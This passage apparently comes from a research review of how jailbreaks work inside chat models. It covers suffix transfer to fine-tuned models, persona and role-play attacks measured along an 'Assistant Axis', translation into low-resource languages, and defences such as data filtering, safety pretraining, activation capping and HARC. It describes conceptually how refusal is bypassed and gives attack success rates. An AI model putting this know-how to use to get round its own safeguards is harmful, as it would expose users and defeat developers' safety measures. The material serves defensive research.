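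Suppose two networks receive an input (p, q) and both output p, but network A stores the input internally as (p, q) and network B stores it as (q, p). Adding 1 to p in the input raises both outputs by 1. But if an attacker adds 1 to the first number stored in each network, only A's output rises, because B stores p second.

A suffix acts as a change to the input, so its transfer shows that two models respond to the text in similar ways, but not that they have the same refusal direction or use the same neurons. A later version, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, proposes that internal attacks transfer only if the models' internal geometries line up. Base and aligned versions of one model are good candidates for such a match because tuning starts from the base model's weights. The refusal directions that transferred in Qwen are an example.

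### Inheritance through later fine-tuning

In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested whether fine-tuned models inherit jailbreak vulnerabilities from their "pretrained" sources, which at first looks like a direct test of whether weaknesses from pretraining survive. They optimised suffixes on several source models and fine-tuned each source on five ordinary datasets covering general instructions, code and mathematics. The suffixes worked significantly better on models fine-tuned from the same source than on models from other sources.

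The measure was the share of 100 harmful requests for which a suffix succeeded on both the source and the fine-tuned model. The table gives this share, averaged over the five fine-tuned versions, for four of the sources. For comparison, the last column gives the success rate of suffixes optimised directly on the fine-tuned models.

| Source model | Suffixes from the source | Suffixes from the fine-tuned model |
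| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 24% | 47% |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 9% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7b-Instruct | 30% | 59% |
| Baichuan2-7b-Chat | 40% | 70% |

An attacker without access to the fine-tuned model thus kept between a third and a little over half of the success available with access.

Tan and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict from the source's hidden states which suffixes would transfer. They tested it on a fine-tuned model that had supplied none of the training labels. For Llama-2-7b-chat, its accuracy was about 75% or higher from roughly the fifteenth layer onward. How good this is depends on how many of the test prompts transferred. If half did, guessing would score 50%, but if only about 24% did, as in the table, always predicting failure would score about 76%. Tan and colleagues describe balancing the test set for a related classifier, and this result is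 much stronger if they also balanced the test set here.

The names in the table reveal the main problem. All of the source models are chat or instruct models, and Tan and colleagues list the safety tuning that each had received. They use "pretrained" to mean the model that existed before their own fine-tuning. The stages were:

| Stage | Example | Role in the experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | Llama 2 7B | None |
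| Instruction and safety tuning | Llama-2-7b-chat | Source of the suffixes |
| Fine-tuning on an ordinary task | Llama-2-7b-chat tuned on mathematics | Target |

The experiment therefore tests only whether weaknesses survive the last fine-tuning step. Weaknesses from pretraining and weaknesses created by safety tuning would both survive it. The step was also small, with a single pass through each dataset, and the fine-tuned models still refused nearly every harmful request without an attack.

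The advantage of a common source doesn't separate the effects of pretraining from those of safety tuning either. Models from the same source share both, along with a chat template and tokenizer, and any of these could help a suffix to transfer. The study gives good evidence that ordinary fine-tuning leaves old weaknesses in place, which matters to companies that build on open chat models, but it doesn't show when those weaknesses arose.

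### Evidence involving base models

A direct test would be to optimise suffixes on a true base model and then try them on its aligned version. Such a study may exist, but none is easy to find. The closest experiments each leave out some part of this test.

*How Trustworthy are Open-Source LLMs?* (2023) compared four base models with their tuned versions when the prompt contained malicious examples. The attack succeeded more often on the tuned versions of Falcon and Mistral than on their base versions, but less often on the tuned versions of MPT and Llama 2. The researchers attribute the first pattern to training that prioritised following instructions, and the second to safety tuning. Post-training can evidently make a model more or less vulnerable. But the attack used examples instead of suffixes, and the comparison relied on raw success rates, which have the problems described earlier.

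*Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues, 2025) found that a suffix that works at one checkpoint during fine-tuning is a good starting point for finding one that works at the next. However, the study tested defences against instructions hidden in documents and started from instruct models.

A defence has been transferred from base models to their aligned versions. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) trained small sets of additional weights on the base versions of Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, then attached them to the instruct versions. These weights protected the instruct models against fixed attacks and repeated attempts about as well as weights trained on the instruct models directly. The directly trained weights seemed to do better against attacks spread over several turns, especially in Qwen. For the defence to keep working, enough of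 the base model's internal organisation must survive post-training. Attacks might transfer for the same reason, but not necessarily, because a defence could rely on the recognition of harm while a suffix acts on the refusal gate.

### The missing experiment

The experiment should optimise suffixes on a base model and on its aligned version, then test each set on both models. The requests, dialogue format, suffix length and search effort should be the same throughout, and the test requests should be ones that the search didn't use.

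Researchers would also need a baseline for each model, measured on the plain requests and on the same requests with a random string as long as the suffix attached. They would then test the suffixes on requests that both models refuse without an attack. That rules out base models that almost never refuse, such as the OLMo 2 1B base model.

Even with these baselines, success rates could mislead. Suppose a suffix always lowers the log odds of refusal by the same amount in both models, so that they share the weakness completely, and that the log odds start at 1 in the base model and 6 in the aligned model. A search on the base model might stop at a suffix that lowers them by 2, since that is enough to make an answer more likely than a refusal. A search on the aligned model would have to continue until it found a much stronger suffix, perhaps one that lowers them by 8.

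| Suffix | Refusal in base model | Refusal in aligned model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 73% | 99.8% |
| Optimised on base model (lowers log odds by 2) | 27% | 98% |
| Optimised on aligned model (lowers log odds by 8) | 0.1% | 12% |

Suffixes from the base model would seem not to transfer, even though both models have the same weakness. A similar effect may explain why, in Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, suffixes from a Llama 3.2 model transferred better to a less robust Qwen model than the Qwen model's suffixes did to Llama. The remedy is to measure the change in log odds in each model and to continue the search on the base model until its suffixes are as strong as those from the aligned model.

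With that measure, each result would have a fairly clear meaning:

| Source of the suffix | Effect on base model | Effect on aligned model | Most likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | Large | Large | The weakness existed after pretraining and survived tuning |
| Base model | Large | Small | Tuning removed the weakness or replaced the part that had it |
| Aligned model | Large | Large | The aligned model's weakness was already in the base model |
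| Aligned model | Small | Large | The suffix exploits something that tuning added or changed |

Suffixes optimised on the base model might also work on the aligned model, while suffixes optimised on the aligned model work only on that model. In that case, safety tuning would have left a weakness from pretraining in place and added a new one.

A large effect on both models wouldn't prove that the weakness was inherited, because some suffixes work on many unrelated models. The experiment also needs comparison suffixes, optimised to the same strength on an aligned model from another family. If these worked just as well, the weakness would be common to language models of this kind rather than specific to one pretraining run.

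The base versions of Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 0.5B refuse often enough for the test, but they may have learned to refuse from chatbot text or instruction data in pretraining. LLaMA 1 and Vicuna are another suitable pair and avoid that problem, but Vicuna's training focused less on safety than that of most later chat models. Researchers would have to run the test with both a plain dialogue and the chat template, because the suffixes that Ben-Tov and colleagues studied act through the template tokens.

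Another design avoids the problem of base models' low refusal rates by comparing only aligned models. Researchers could give one base model two different kinds of safety tuning, and give two different base models the same tuning. It would be evidence that the weakness comes from pretraining if suffixes transferred better between the models with a common base, and from safety tuning if they transferred better between the models with the same tuning. As in the study by Chang and colleagues, the result would depend on how much the base models and the kinds of tuning differed.

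Even a base model that never refuses could be informative, because the dominance score doesn't depend on the model's answer. Researchers could take suffixes that work on an aligned OLMo model and measure how strongly they dominate attention at the end of the same prompts in the base model. If dominance were equally high in both models, the suffixes would be using an attention mechanism from pretraining to defeat a safeguard added later. If it were high only in the aligned model, tuning would have helped create the mechanism that the suffixes use.

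## Attacks that give the model another character

A role-play attack uses ordinary language instead of an optimised string. The attacker tells the model to speak as a character who would help with the harmful request, such as a criminal or a chatbot without morals. Base models can write as almost anyone, so these attacks seem to exploit an ability learned in pretraining.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out the theory behind this view. To predict the next words of a novel or a forum argument, a model has to track who is speaking and what that person would say. Pretraining therefore teaches it to imitate many characters, or personas. Post-training selects one of them, the Assistant, and refines its traits.

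If this is right, safety tuning mostly teaches the model that the Assistant refuses. Its examples contain little evidence about how a smuggler would respond, and a smuggler in pretraining text would probably help. A role-play attack could then work by having the model play a character that tuning never taught to refuse. This would be another case of mismatched generalisation, in which the speaker is unfamiliar rather than the format. Tuning can also cover other characters, as it apparently did in Claude v1.3.

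The theory explains optimised suffixes less well. Marks and colleagues doubt that a model expects the Assistant to be more compliant when a request ends in gibberish. They suggest that these suffixes exploit bugs in the network that disrupt its portrayal of the Assistant.

### How researchers compute the Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the Assistant's place among other characters in the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They listed 275 roles, from consultant and tutor to ghost and swarm, and wrote five system prompts for each with another model's help. Each model answered 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role. An automatic judge sorted the answers by how fully the model had taken on the role. The researchers averaged the model's activations over the answers that were sufficiently in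 role to get a vector for each role, and used answers to the same questions without a role to get a vector for the default Assistant.

They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Between 4 and 19 directions captured 70% of the variation among roles. In all three models, the leading direction ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles such as reviewer and analyst. The default Assistant lay within 3% of the full range from the end of this direction. It was somewhere in the middle on the next nine directions.

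For most experiments, Lu and colleagues used a simpler difference of means:

v = (average activation as the Assistant) − (average of the fully played roles)

They call this the Assistant Axis. Its cosine similarity with the leading direction was above 0.71 in the middle layer of every model. This agreement is meaningful because the leading direction was computed from the role vectors alone, without the default Assistant. But many roles contributed two vectors, one from answers that fully played the role and one from answers in which the model still called itself an AI. Including both probably made closeness to the Assistant account for more of the variation among the vectors.

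### Persona jailbreaks and the axis

Lu and colleagues tested the models on 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and a system prompt that described a character likely to answer it. The models gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when they received only the question.

Steering towards the Assistant end of the axis greatly reduced harmful answers, so position on the axis affects whether these attacks work. It increased refusals only slightly, and only in some models. More often, the model answered harmlessly. For example, when Llama was playing an eco-extremist and was asked how to disrupt businesses that damage the environment, steering led it to suggest boycotts and reports to regulators. Steering away from the Assistant made the jailbreaks only slightly more successful.

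In a separate experiment, the model answered an unrelated question in one of the 275 roles and then received a harmful question. Models that had moved further from the Assistant in the first answer gave more harmful second answers, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Distance from the Assistant therefore explains only about 15% to 27% of the variation. The particular character also matters. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

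The shift can also reverse within a conversation. In one example, a prompt made Qwen play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and its activations moved far from the Assistant end. Ordinary requests for explanations gradually moved them back toward it. When the user then asked how to get a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs, although it had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions.

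*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related shift in models fine-tuned to have an evil character. Successful persona jailbreaks moved the models' activations strongly along a direction for "evil", while failed direct requests did not. This is weaker evidence about the cause, because the activations came from the answers, and a harmful answer would probably shift them further toward "evil" than a refusal would, however the attack worked.

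### Activation capping

Steering shifts every activation, including those of a model that is already behaving as the Assistant. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which acts only when the model has moved too far away. With v scaled to length 1 and τ as the lowest projection allowed, it replaces an activation h with

h′ = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Suppose τ is 5. If the projection of h on the axis is 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds three units of v and raises the projection to 5. If the projection is 7, the minimum is 0 and h stays the same.

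They set τ at the 25th percentile of the projections in their recorded answers, which was close to the Assistant's own average. The best settings capped layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80. This cut harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Some scores rose slightly. With the cap on, Qwen still agreed to play the information broker, but it refused the harmful questions or suggested ethical alternatives.

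Even after a 60% cut, at least a quarter of the attacks must still have worked, because all three models had given harmful answers at least 65% of the time before capping. Without a jailbreak, the rate was 4.5% or less. The remaining successes mean that either the axis misses part of the change of character, or persona jailbreaks also weaken refusal in another way. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the cap based on results from these kinds of tests, so capping may do somewhat worse against new attacks.

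### A compliant character and the refusal direction

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, found one such way. They computed a direction for a compliant character in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by comparing each model's activations when it was instructed to be compliant and when it was instructed to be the opposite. They added this direction at layer 20 while the models responded to 313 harmful requests. They then tried to restore refusal by adding the refusal direction at various layers or by removing the compliant direction.

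| Intervention | Llama refusals | Qwen refusals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Compliant direction added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Same, with refusal direction added at layer 14 | 2.6% | 23.0% |
| Same, with refusal direction added at layer 22 | 42.8% | 69.6% |
| Same, with refusal direction added at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5% | 70.0% |
| Same, with compliant direction removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
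| Same, with compliant direction removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Same, with compliant direction removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| Same, with a random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |

Fewer refusals did not always mean more harmful answers. When the compliant direction was added, 42% of Llama's responses bypassed refusal, but 56% were degenerate text.

Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes a refusal, but that the compliant character keeps later layers from expressing it. Part of this conclusion follows from the experiment's design, because a vector added at layer 20 can't affect earlier layers, and removing it at layer 20 undoes the addition. The results from layers 22 and 24 are more informative. Removing the compliant direction at layer 22 still restored most of Llama's refusals, but removing it at layer 24 restored only about half, so by then much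 of the added signal had already taken effect. A real role-play prompt is present from the first layer and could interfere much earlier, for example with the transfer of the harm signal that Chowdhury and colleagues studied.

The failure at layer 14 is also hard to interpret. With that combination, one automatic judge rated 98.1% of Llama's responses unsafe, while another gave them a harmfulness score of 0.8%. The two added vectors may have disrupted the output, and Zhong and Li acknowledge that adding vectors early could cause a separate kind of failure.

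Even so, the experiment limits what a single refusal direction can explain. Adding the direction can make an ordinary chat model refuse harmless requests. But when Zhong and Li added it at layer 14 of a model they had steered towards compliance, it did not restore refusal even of harmful requests. Later layers seem to combine the direction's signal with others, so its effect depends on the rest of the model's state.

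The compliant direction had a cosine of −0.18 with the refusal direction in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. Zhong and Li argue that the two are too close to perpendicular for one to cancel the other directly. But cancellation also depends on the vector's length, and at a cosine of −0.18, a vector about five and a half times as long as the refusal signal would cancel it completely. The failure at layer 14 is some evidence against simple cancellation. If that were the mechanism, adding the vector early should have helped as much as adding it late, provided the added signal lasted until layer 20.

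*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) also found that refusal and character need separate treatment. In its role-play test, attacks succeeded 38.0% of the time when the researchers only strengthened refusal, 79.5% when they only suppressed the persona direction, and 17.5% when they did both. Strengthening refusal made many responses begin with a disclaimer, but some of those responses went on to comply.

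The compliant character's direction points very slightly towards the Assistant: its cosine with the Assistant Axis was 0.10 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. A model can therefore stop refusing while remaining recognisably an assistant, and a cap on the Assistant Axis would probably do little to prevent that. Zhong and Li extracted the direction partly with questions that asked for facts without warnings or caveats, so it may represent willingness to answer more than a character. Moving the model out of the Assistant's region is at best an incomplete explanation of how role-play attacks work.

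### The Assistant in other languages

Chat models tend to be less safe in languages with little text on the web, and translating a harmful request into one of these languages can be enough to get an answer. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) tested whether the Assistant differs between languages. They computed an Assistant Axis for Qwen3-32B in each of 31 languages, using 30 roles and 50 questions that another model translated.

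Two separate English runs produced axes with a cosine of 0.969. The axes for the other languages had cosines with the English one ranging from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili, with an average of 0.743. Noise can't account for most of the difference in Swahili, because two Swahili runs agreed at 0.886. The similarity followed the amount of web text in each language:

| Share of web pages in Common Crawl | Average cosine with the English axis |
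| --- | --- |
| Above 1% | 0.846 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 0.777 |
| Below 0.1% | 0.577 |

In languages with less text, the default Assistant also lay nearer the role-playing end of the English axis, so a role-play attack might not need to move the model as far to succeed. Yoo and colleagues found some support for this. Attacks that produced fully harmful answers moved the model along the axis by 0.080 of the typical activation length in languages with the most text and by 0.057 in those with the least. But the comparison covers only two languages in one group and three in the other, and the two groups' confidence intervals overlap.

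The explanation has other weaknesses. Swahili activations may score low on the English axis because the Assistant's direction is different in Swahili, not because the Assistant is closer to role-playing in that language. When asked to play a role, Qwen fully did so in 82% of answers in the languages with the most text and only 38% in those with the least. If the Assistant were easier to displace in the languages with the least text, Qwen might be expected to adopt roles more often in them, although its poorer command of those languages could also lower the rate. Chinese doesn't fit the pattern either. Its axis had a cosine of only 0.62 with the English one, yet Qwen gave no fully harmful answers to the role-play attack in Chinese.

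The effect on behaviour was also small. Yoo and colleagues steered Qwen away from the Assistant during role-play attacks in nine languages. Using each language's own axis produced fully harmful answers only 2.1 percentage points more often than using the English axis. The rate of fully harmful answers was already 51% without steering.

A different Assistant may therefore contribute to weaker safety against role-play in some languages, but it is less likely to explain why translation alone works. A request that is only translated doesn't ask for another character, and the model may recognise the harm less reliably. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* found roughly parallel refusal directions across 14 languages, which suggests that the refusal signal is largely shared. However, Yoo and colleagues cite a study in which the English signal carried over poorly to four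 African languages. The results don't point to one stage of training, because languages with little web text probably also have few post-training examples.

### How much of the Assistant comes from pretraining

Lu and colleagues took the Assistant Axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base versions' completions of openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant led the completions to describe more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. The models also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. So the axis was already associated with helpful people before post-training. Lu and colleagues think its association with being an AI came later.

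In the other test, they recomputed the role vectors in base Gemma, using answers that the chat model had written. The leading direction had a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the chat model's. The base model evidently distinguishes the same characters when it reads them, but the test doesn't show that it would produce an Assistant of its own.

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues provide better evidence for individual traits in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026). They followed directions for evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous behaviour through 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. At each checkpoint, they had the model continue descriptions of a character with the trait and of one without it, and took the difference in average activations as the direction. Directions that could steer the model appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, although the effect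 for humour remained weak throughout. Directions from early checkpoints could also steer the finished instruct model. The results were similar in Apertus 8B, except that most directions for evil taken before late in pretraining had almost no effect on its instruct version.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that these directions come from pretraining and that post-training only adjusts how strongly the model expresses them. This conclusion is slightly too strong for the earliest directions, which had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those at the end of pretraining. Steering can work despite so little overlap, so an ablation test would show more clearly whether the instruct model still depends on the early directions.

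None of these base-model tests included a jailbreak. The attack success rates, the capping results, the effect of a compliant character and the differences between languages all come from chat models. For a more direct test, researchers could give harmful requests, with and without a role, to a base model that often refuses in dialogue, such as Gemma 2 9B. They could then check whether the role reduces refusals and moves activations along the same axis as in the chat version. The result is hard to predict, because describing the speaker as a helpful AI assistant can also raise a base model's refusal rate.

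Tuning clearly creates part of the Assistant. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that post-trained models can recognise when they are generating a text themselves, while base models can't. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a view that post-training assembles the Assistant from fragments of many speakers instead of choosing one. Training can also add traits that no character in the pretraining text is likely to have had. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on stories about human characters, and the Assistant picked up arbitrary habits from the characters it resembled, such as mentioning crows after an unrelated trigger. Marks and colleagues accept that some of a chat model's representations are new. They add that inherited representations may be easier to interpret, which would lead researchers to find them more often and overestimate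 how much tuning reuses from pretraining.

*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) gives evidence of when tuning adds one trait, a preference for harmless tasks. In its test, a coin flip in the user's message decides whether the Assistant gets a harmful or a harmless task. The base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives the two sides about equal probability, while the post-trained version gives more to the side that leads to the harmless task. In OLMo 3, this bias appeared at the DPO stage of the instruct model's training, but at no stage of the parallel Think model's training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also found that the evil and sycophantic directions lost much of their effect at the DPO stage.

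OLMo 3 already refused many harmful requests after supervised fine-tuning, before the Assistant's preference for harmless tasks appeared, so its refusals can't simply result from that preference.

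## Where to place safety interventions

Developers can address a weakness at the stage of training that caused it or elsewhere. They can keep harmful knowledge out of the model, change how it tends to behave after pretraining, strengthen its refusal gate, or leave the model unchanged and use its internal harm signal to block requests. Each of these options still allows some attacks.

### Keeping harmful knowledge out

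A jailbreak can't extract what a model never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering the training text could keep a model from learning biology relevant to weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with the full text and some with filtered text.

The full filter first flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms, then used a small classifier to select which flagged documents to remove. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, or 8.4% of the pretraining documents. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

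The researchers tested the models on multiple-choice biology questions as a proxy for weapons knowledge, leaving out questions that models could answer from the options alone. The unfiltered model got 43% right and the filtered models got 34% to 35%; guessing would give 25%. When the models had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance. General ability hardly changed. With the less strict filter, the score on a broad knowledge test fell from 45.7% to 44.7%, and scores on three other tests rose slightly.

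Filtering had its strongest results against attackers who can retrain the model. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about the filtered subject, more than ten times as much as models protected by existing post-training methods. One of those methods, Circuit Breaking, fine-tunes a model so that harmful text no longer produces its usual internal activations. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles soon undid Circuit Breaking, but it didn't restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

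The main gap in filtering is that a model can still use information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstracts. Circuit Breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination of them withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can already find the right passage gains less from a model that reads it for them. If only the developer runs the model, the gap could even be useful, since the developer could add sensitive documents to the prompt for trusted users only.

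Filtering doesn't make a model refuse, so a jailbreak could still get a filtered model to try to answer, but the answer would be worse. Filtering also suits only knowledge that most users can do without. A model couldn't stay useful if everything that might help with fraud or harassment were filtered out.

### Changing the model's dispositions in pretraining

A model that lacks some knowledge may still comply with harmful requests. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce this compliance by changing the training data. They scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of it.

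Their full method rewrites and tags harmful text as well as deleting it. Another model rewrote moderately harmful passages to explain their context and risks, which produced about 100 billion tokens. The researchers turned the worst passages into dialogues in which one speaker refuses a harmful request, and then into articles explaining what was wrong with the request. They also inserted a warning tag at 5% of positions in text that remained unsafe. When the trained model writes an answer, a search procedure can discard the possible continuations after which the model gives the tag the highest probability.

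The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers at three points.

| When tested | Ordinary pretraining | Safety pretraining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After pretraining | 44% | 11% |
| After safety tuning | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| After further fine-tuning on school mathematics | 38.8% | 8.4% |

Maini and colleagues call these attack success rates, but the prompts were harmful requests from public test sets, not jailbreaks in the sense used here. For the base models, they rewrote the requests as unfinished texts. Safety tuning alone made every model refuse nearly all of the requests, so safety pretraining showed no advantage until the mathematics training made the models refuse less often. This is good evidence that safety pretraining makes refusal last longer through further training, but much weaker evidence that it makes refusal harder to get around with a clever prompt.

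The result also doesn't show that the weakness came from pretraining. The refusal dialogues resemble the examples developers use for safety tuning, so to some extent Maini and colleagues moved safety tuning to an earlier stage. They did test the timing of the warning tags. After the mathematics training, the model given the tags in pretraining gave harmful answers about 8% of the time, compared with about 30% for a model given them only in fine-tuning. But the second model had ordinary pretraining, so it apparently also wasn't trained on the rewritten text, refusal dialogues and moral lessons.

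Adding the ingredients one at a time shows more clearly which ones helped. All of these figures come from models that were safety-tuned and then trained on mathematics.

| Pretraining text | Harmful answers |
| --- | --- |
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten harmful text added | 33.6% |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| Moral lessons added | 20.0% |
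| Warning tags added | About 8% |

Deleting harmful text without adding anything seems to have made the model slightly worse. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model can't learn how to respond to unsafe material it has never seen. A gap of five percentage points could also be due to chance, since Chang and colleagues found that models from two pretraining runs on the same data can fail in quite different ways.

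O'Brien and colleagues found a similar problem when they attacked two of these models, one pretrained on ordinary data and one on filtered data. The filtered model was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning, and it was much easier to jailbreak with a prompt full of examples in which an assistant complies. Circuit Breaking, applied after all the other training, protected both models. So in one of the few comparisons with the same models and attacks, the late intervention worked better than the early one.

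O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for biology because precise facts come from a small number of documents, so deleting those documents removes the facts. Filtering would not work for compliance because complying with a request is a style of response, which a model can pick up from almost any text in which someone helps someone else. This explanation is plausible, but the two experiments differed in model size, filter and training data. A cleaner test would apply both filters to the same pretraining text.

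The full method is expensive because developers have to score the whole corpus, generate a large amount of new text and pretrain a model before they know whether the mixture works. Its effect on ordinary use is less clear. Maini and colleagues mention a modest increase in unnecessary refusals in their introduction, but they found no increase when they tested 300 harmless requests that sound harmful.

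### Whether refusal survives without its direction

If safety pretraining spreads refusal more widely through the network, removing a single direction should weaken refusal less. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) tested this on six of the models Maini and colleagues released. They gave each model 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests, before and after removing what they took to be its refusal direction.

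The model trained only on rewritten text refused harmful requests most often at first but lost many of those refusals. Adding either warning tags or refusal dialogues to the rewritten text made refusal harder to remove, and the model with all the ingredients lost the least. Models trained on unfiltered text or only on the safest text also lost refusals. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that refusal training alone is the most fragile approach. However, any of the six models that had refusal dialogues also had rewritten text, so the study did not test the dialogues alone, and they appeared to help when added.

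The way they found the direction raises a more serious doubt. They describe subtracting each group's average from its activations, combining the harmful and harmless groups, and taking the direction along which the combined data vary most. For example, if harmful prompts have values of 9 and 11 along some direction and harmless prompts have values of 1 and 3, subtracting the group averages leaves −1 and 1 in both groups, which removes the gap between harmful and harmless. If the researchers followed this description exactly, the direction they removed may have had little to do with refusal.

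Removing the direction caused a large loss of refusals in Llama 3.3, so it must have hit something relevant there. But it caused none in Qwen3, and a model could pass this test because the method picked the wrong direction. The sample was also only 50 requests, so a refusal rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The names of the released files also suggest that the model with all of the ingredients had a later version of the instruction tuning than the other five.

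### Writing about AI in the pretraining text

Pretraining text about AI can also affect how a model behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters with different amounts of text about AI systems that behave well or badly. Extra synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, while extra documents about aligned AI reduced their misalignment score from 45% to 9%.

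This fits the theory that post-training selects an Assistant from characters the model has already learned. If most of the AIs in the training text are treacherous, the model may start with a worse idea of what an AI assistant is like. Including fewer villainous AIs in that text might make the model play one less readily, which would help against attacks that work by changing the character.

That is speculation, however, and the drop from 45% to 9% doesn't measure it. Misaligned behaviour covers more than complying with harmful requests, and a well-aligned model can still comply with a harmful request that is disguised. Tice and colleagues also found that post-training weakened the effects without eliminating them. The weaker effects are the relevant ones because attackers usually target models that have already been post-trained. The researchers recommend this kind of pretraining as a complement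 to post-training.

### Tying refusal to recognised harm

Many successful jailbreaks leave intact the model's internal signal that a request is harmful, but stop that signal from producing a refusal. A more direct fix is to strengthen the link between the signal and refusal, which *HARC* does by fine-tuning a finished model with a small set of added weights.

Let p₁ be the cosine between the harmfulness direction and the residual stream at the end of the request, and p₂ the cosine between the refusal direction and the residual stream at the end of the prompt. For each harmful training prompt, the method adds a penalty of

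max(0, m − p₁) + max(0, m − p₂)

where m is a minimum that both values should reach. If m is 0.5, a prompt with p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.1 has a penalty of 0.4, all of it from the missing refusal signal. For harmless prompts the penalty is on any positive value of either cosine. Two further terms train the model to refuse harmful requests in words and to keep its original predictions on harmless ones.

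The method applies the same penalty to the activations averaged over the first 32 tokens of the answer. It does so because the model's activations often seemed to represent content as harmful while the model was writing it, even when the request had been reworded to hide the harm. *Any-Depth Alignment*, however, found that harm was hard to read from the activations at tokens a model had just written. The two findings may be compatible, because *HARC* reports each attack's result at the token where its signal was strongest.

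The penalty does not make refusal depend on recognised harm, since training can raise the two cosines separately. However, the trained model showed evidence that refusal and recognised harm had become linked. In the layers that the method targeted, the harmfulness and refusal directions were more similar than before. Persona attacks and rewritten requests, each of which had suppressed one of the two signals, now activated both.

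*HARC* compares the method with several others on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using the same four jailbreaks. Each cell shows the jailbreaks' average success rate, followed by the share of harmless but harmful-sounding requests that the model refused.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 43.0% / 10.9% | 63.2% / 9.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on refusals | 15.7% / 23.9% | 25.7% / 33.9% |
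| DPO | 6.7% / 48.8% | 32.4% / 16.5% |
| Circuit Breaking | 12.0% / 11.3% | 50.9% / 5.7% |
| RepBend | 7.8% / 87.8% | 1.9% / 100% |
| HARC | 9.2% / 3.5% | 13.3% / 2.6% |
| HARC with DPO | 1.5% / 10.0% | 26.0% / 5.7% |

RepBend, which also reshapes a model's internal representations, gives the lowest jailbreak success rate on Qwen because it makes the model refuse every prompt in the over-refusal test. HARC best balances resistance to jailbreaks against over-refusal, and average scores on five tests of general ability stayed about the same. Adding DPO to HARC helped Llama considerably but made Qwen easier to jailbreak, so the best combination depends on the model.

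The closest comparison is with supervised fine-tuning, which used the same harmful and harmless training prompts. HARC added a penalty on the two directions, but it also trained the model to keep its original predictions on harmless prompts. The second difference could explain much of the improvement in over-refusal. Adding the same restriction to supervised fine-tuning would show how much the link itself contributes.

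Requests hidden in code remain the main failure. Their success rate fell only from 35.0% to 29.0% in Llama and from 41.7% to 34.0% in Qwen. These prompts produce almost no harm or refusal signal, so training has little to amplify. The method worked better in Llama-3.1-70B, where it reduced the success rate of the same attack from 68.8% to 24.2% and those of the other three to below 1%.

The four attacks didn't include optimised suffixes or prefilled answers, and none was designed to defeat HARC. An attacker with access to the weights can undo HARC's protection with about 160 harmful examples. According to *HARC*, the narrow change that preserves the model's abilities is also easier to reverse than a broader one.

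### Varying the words of refusal

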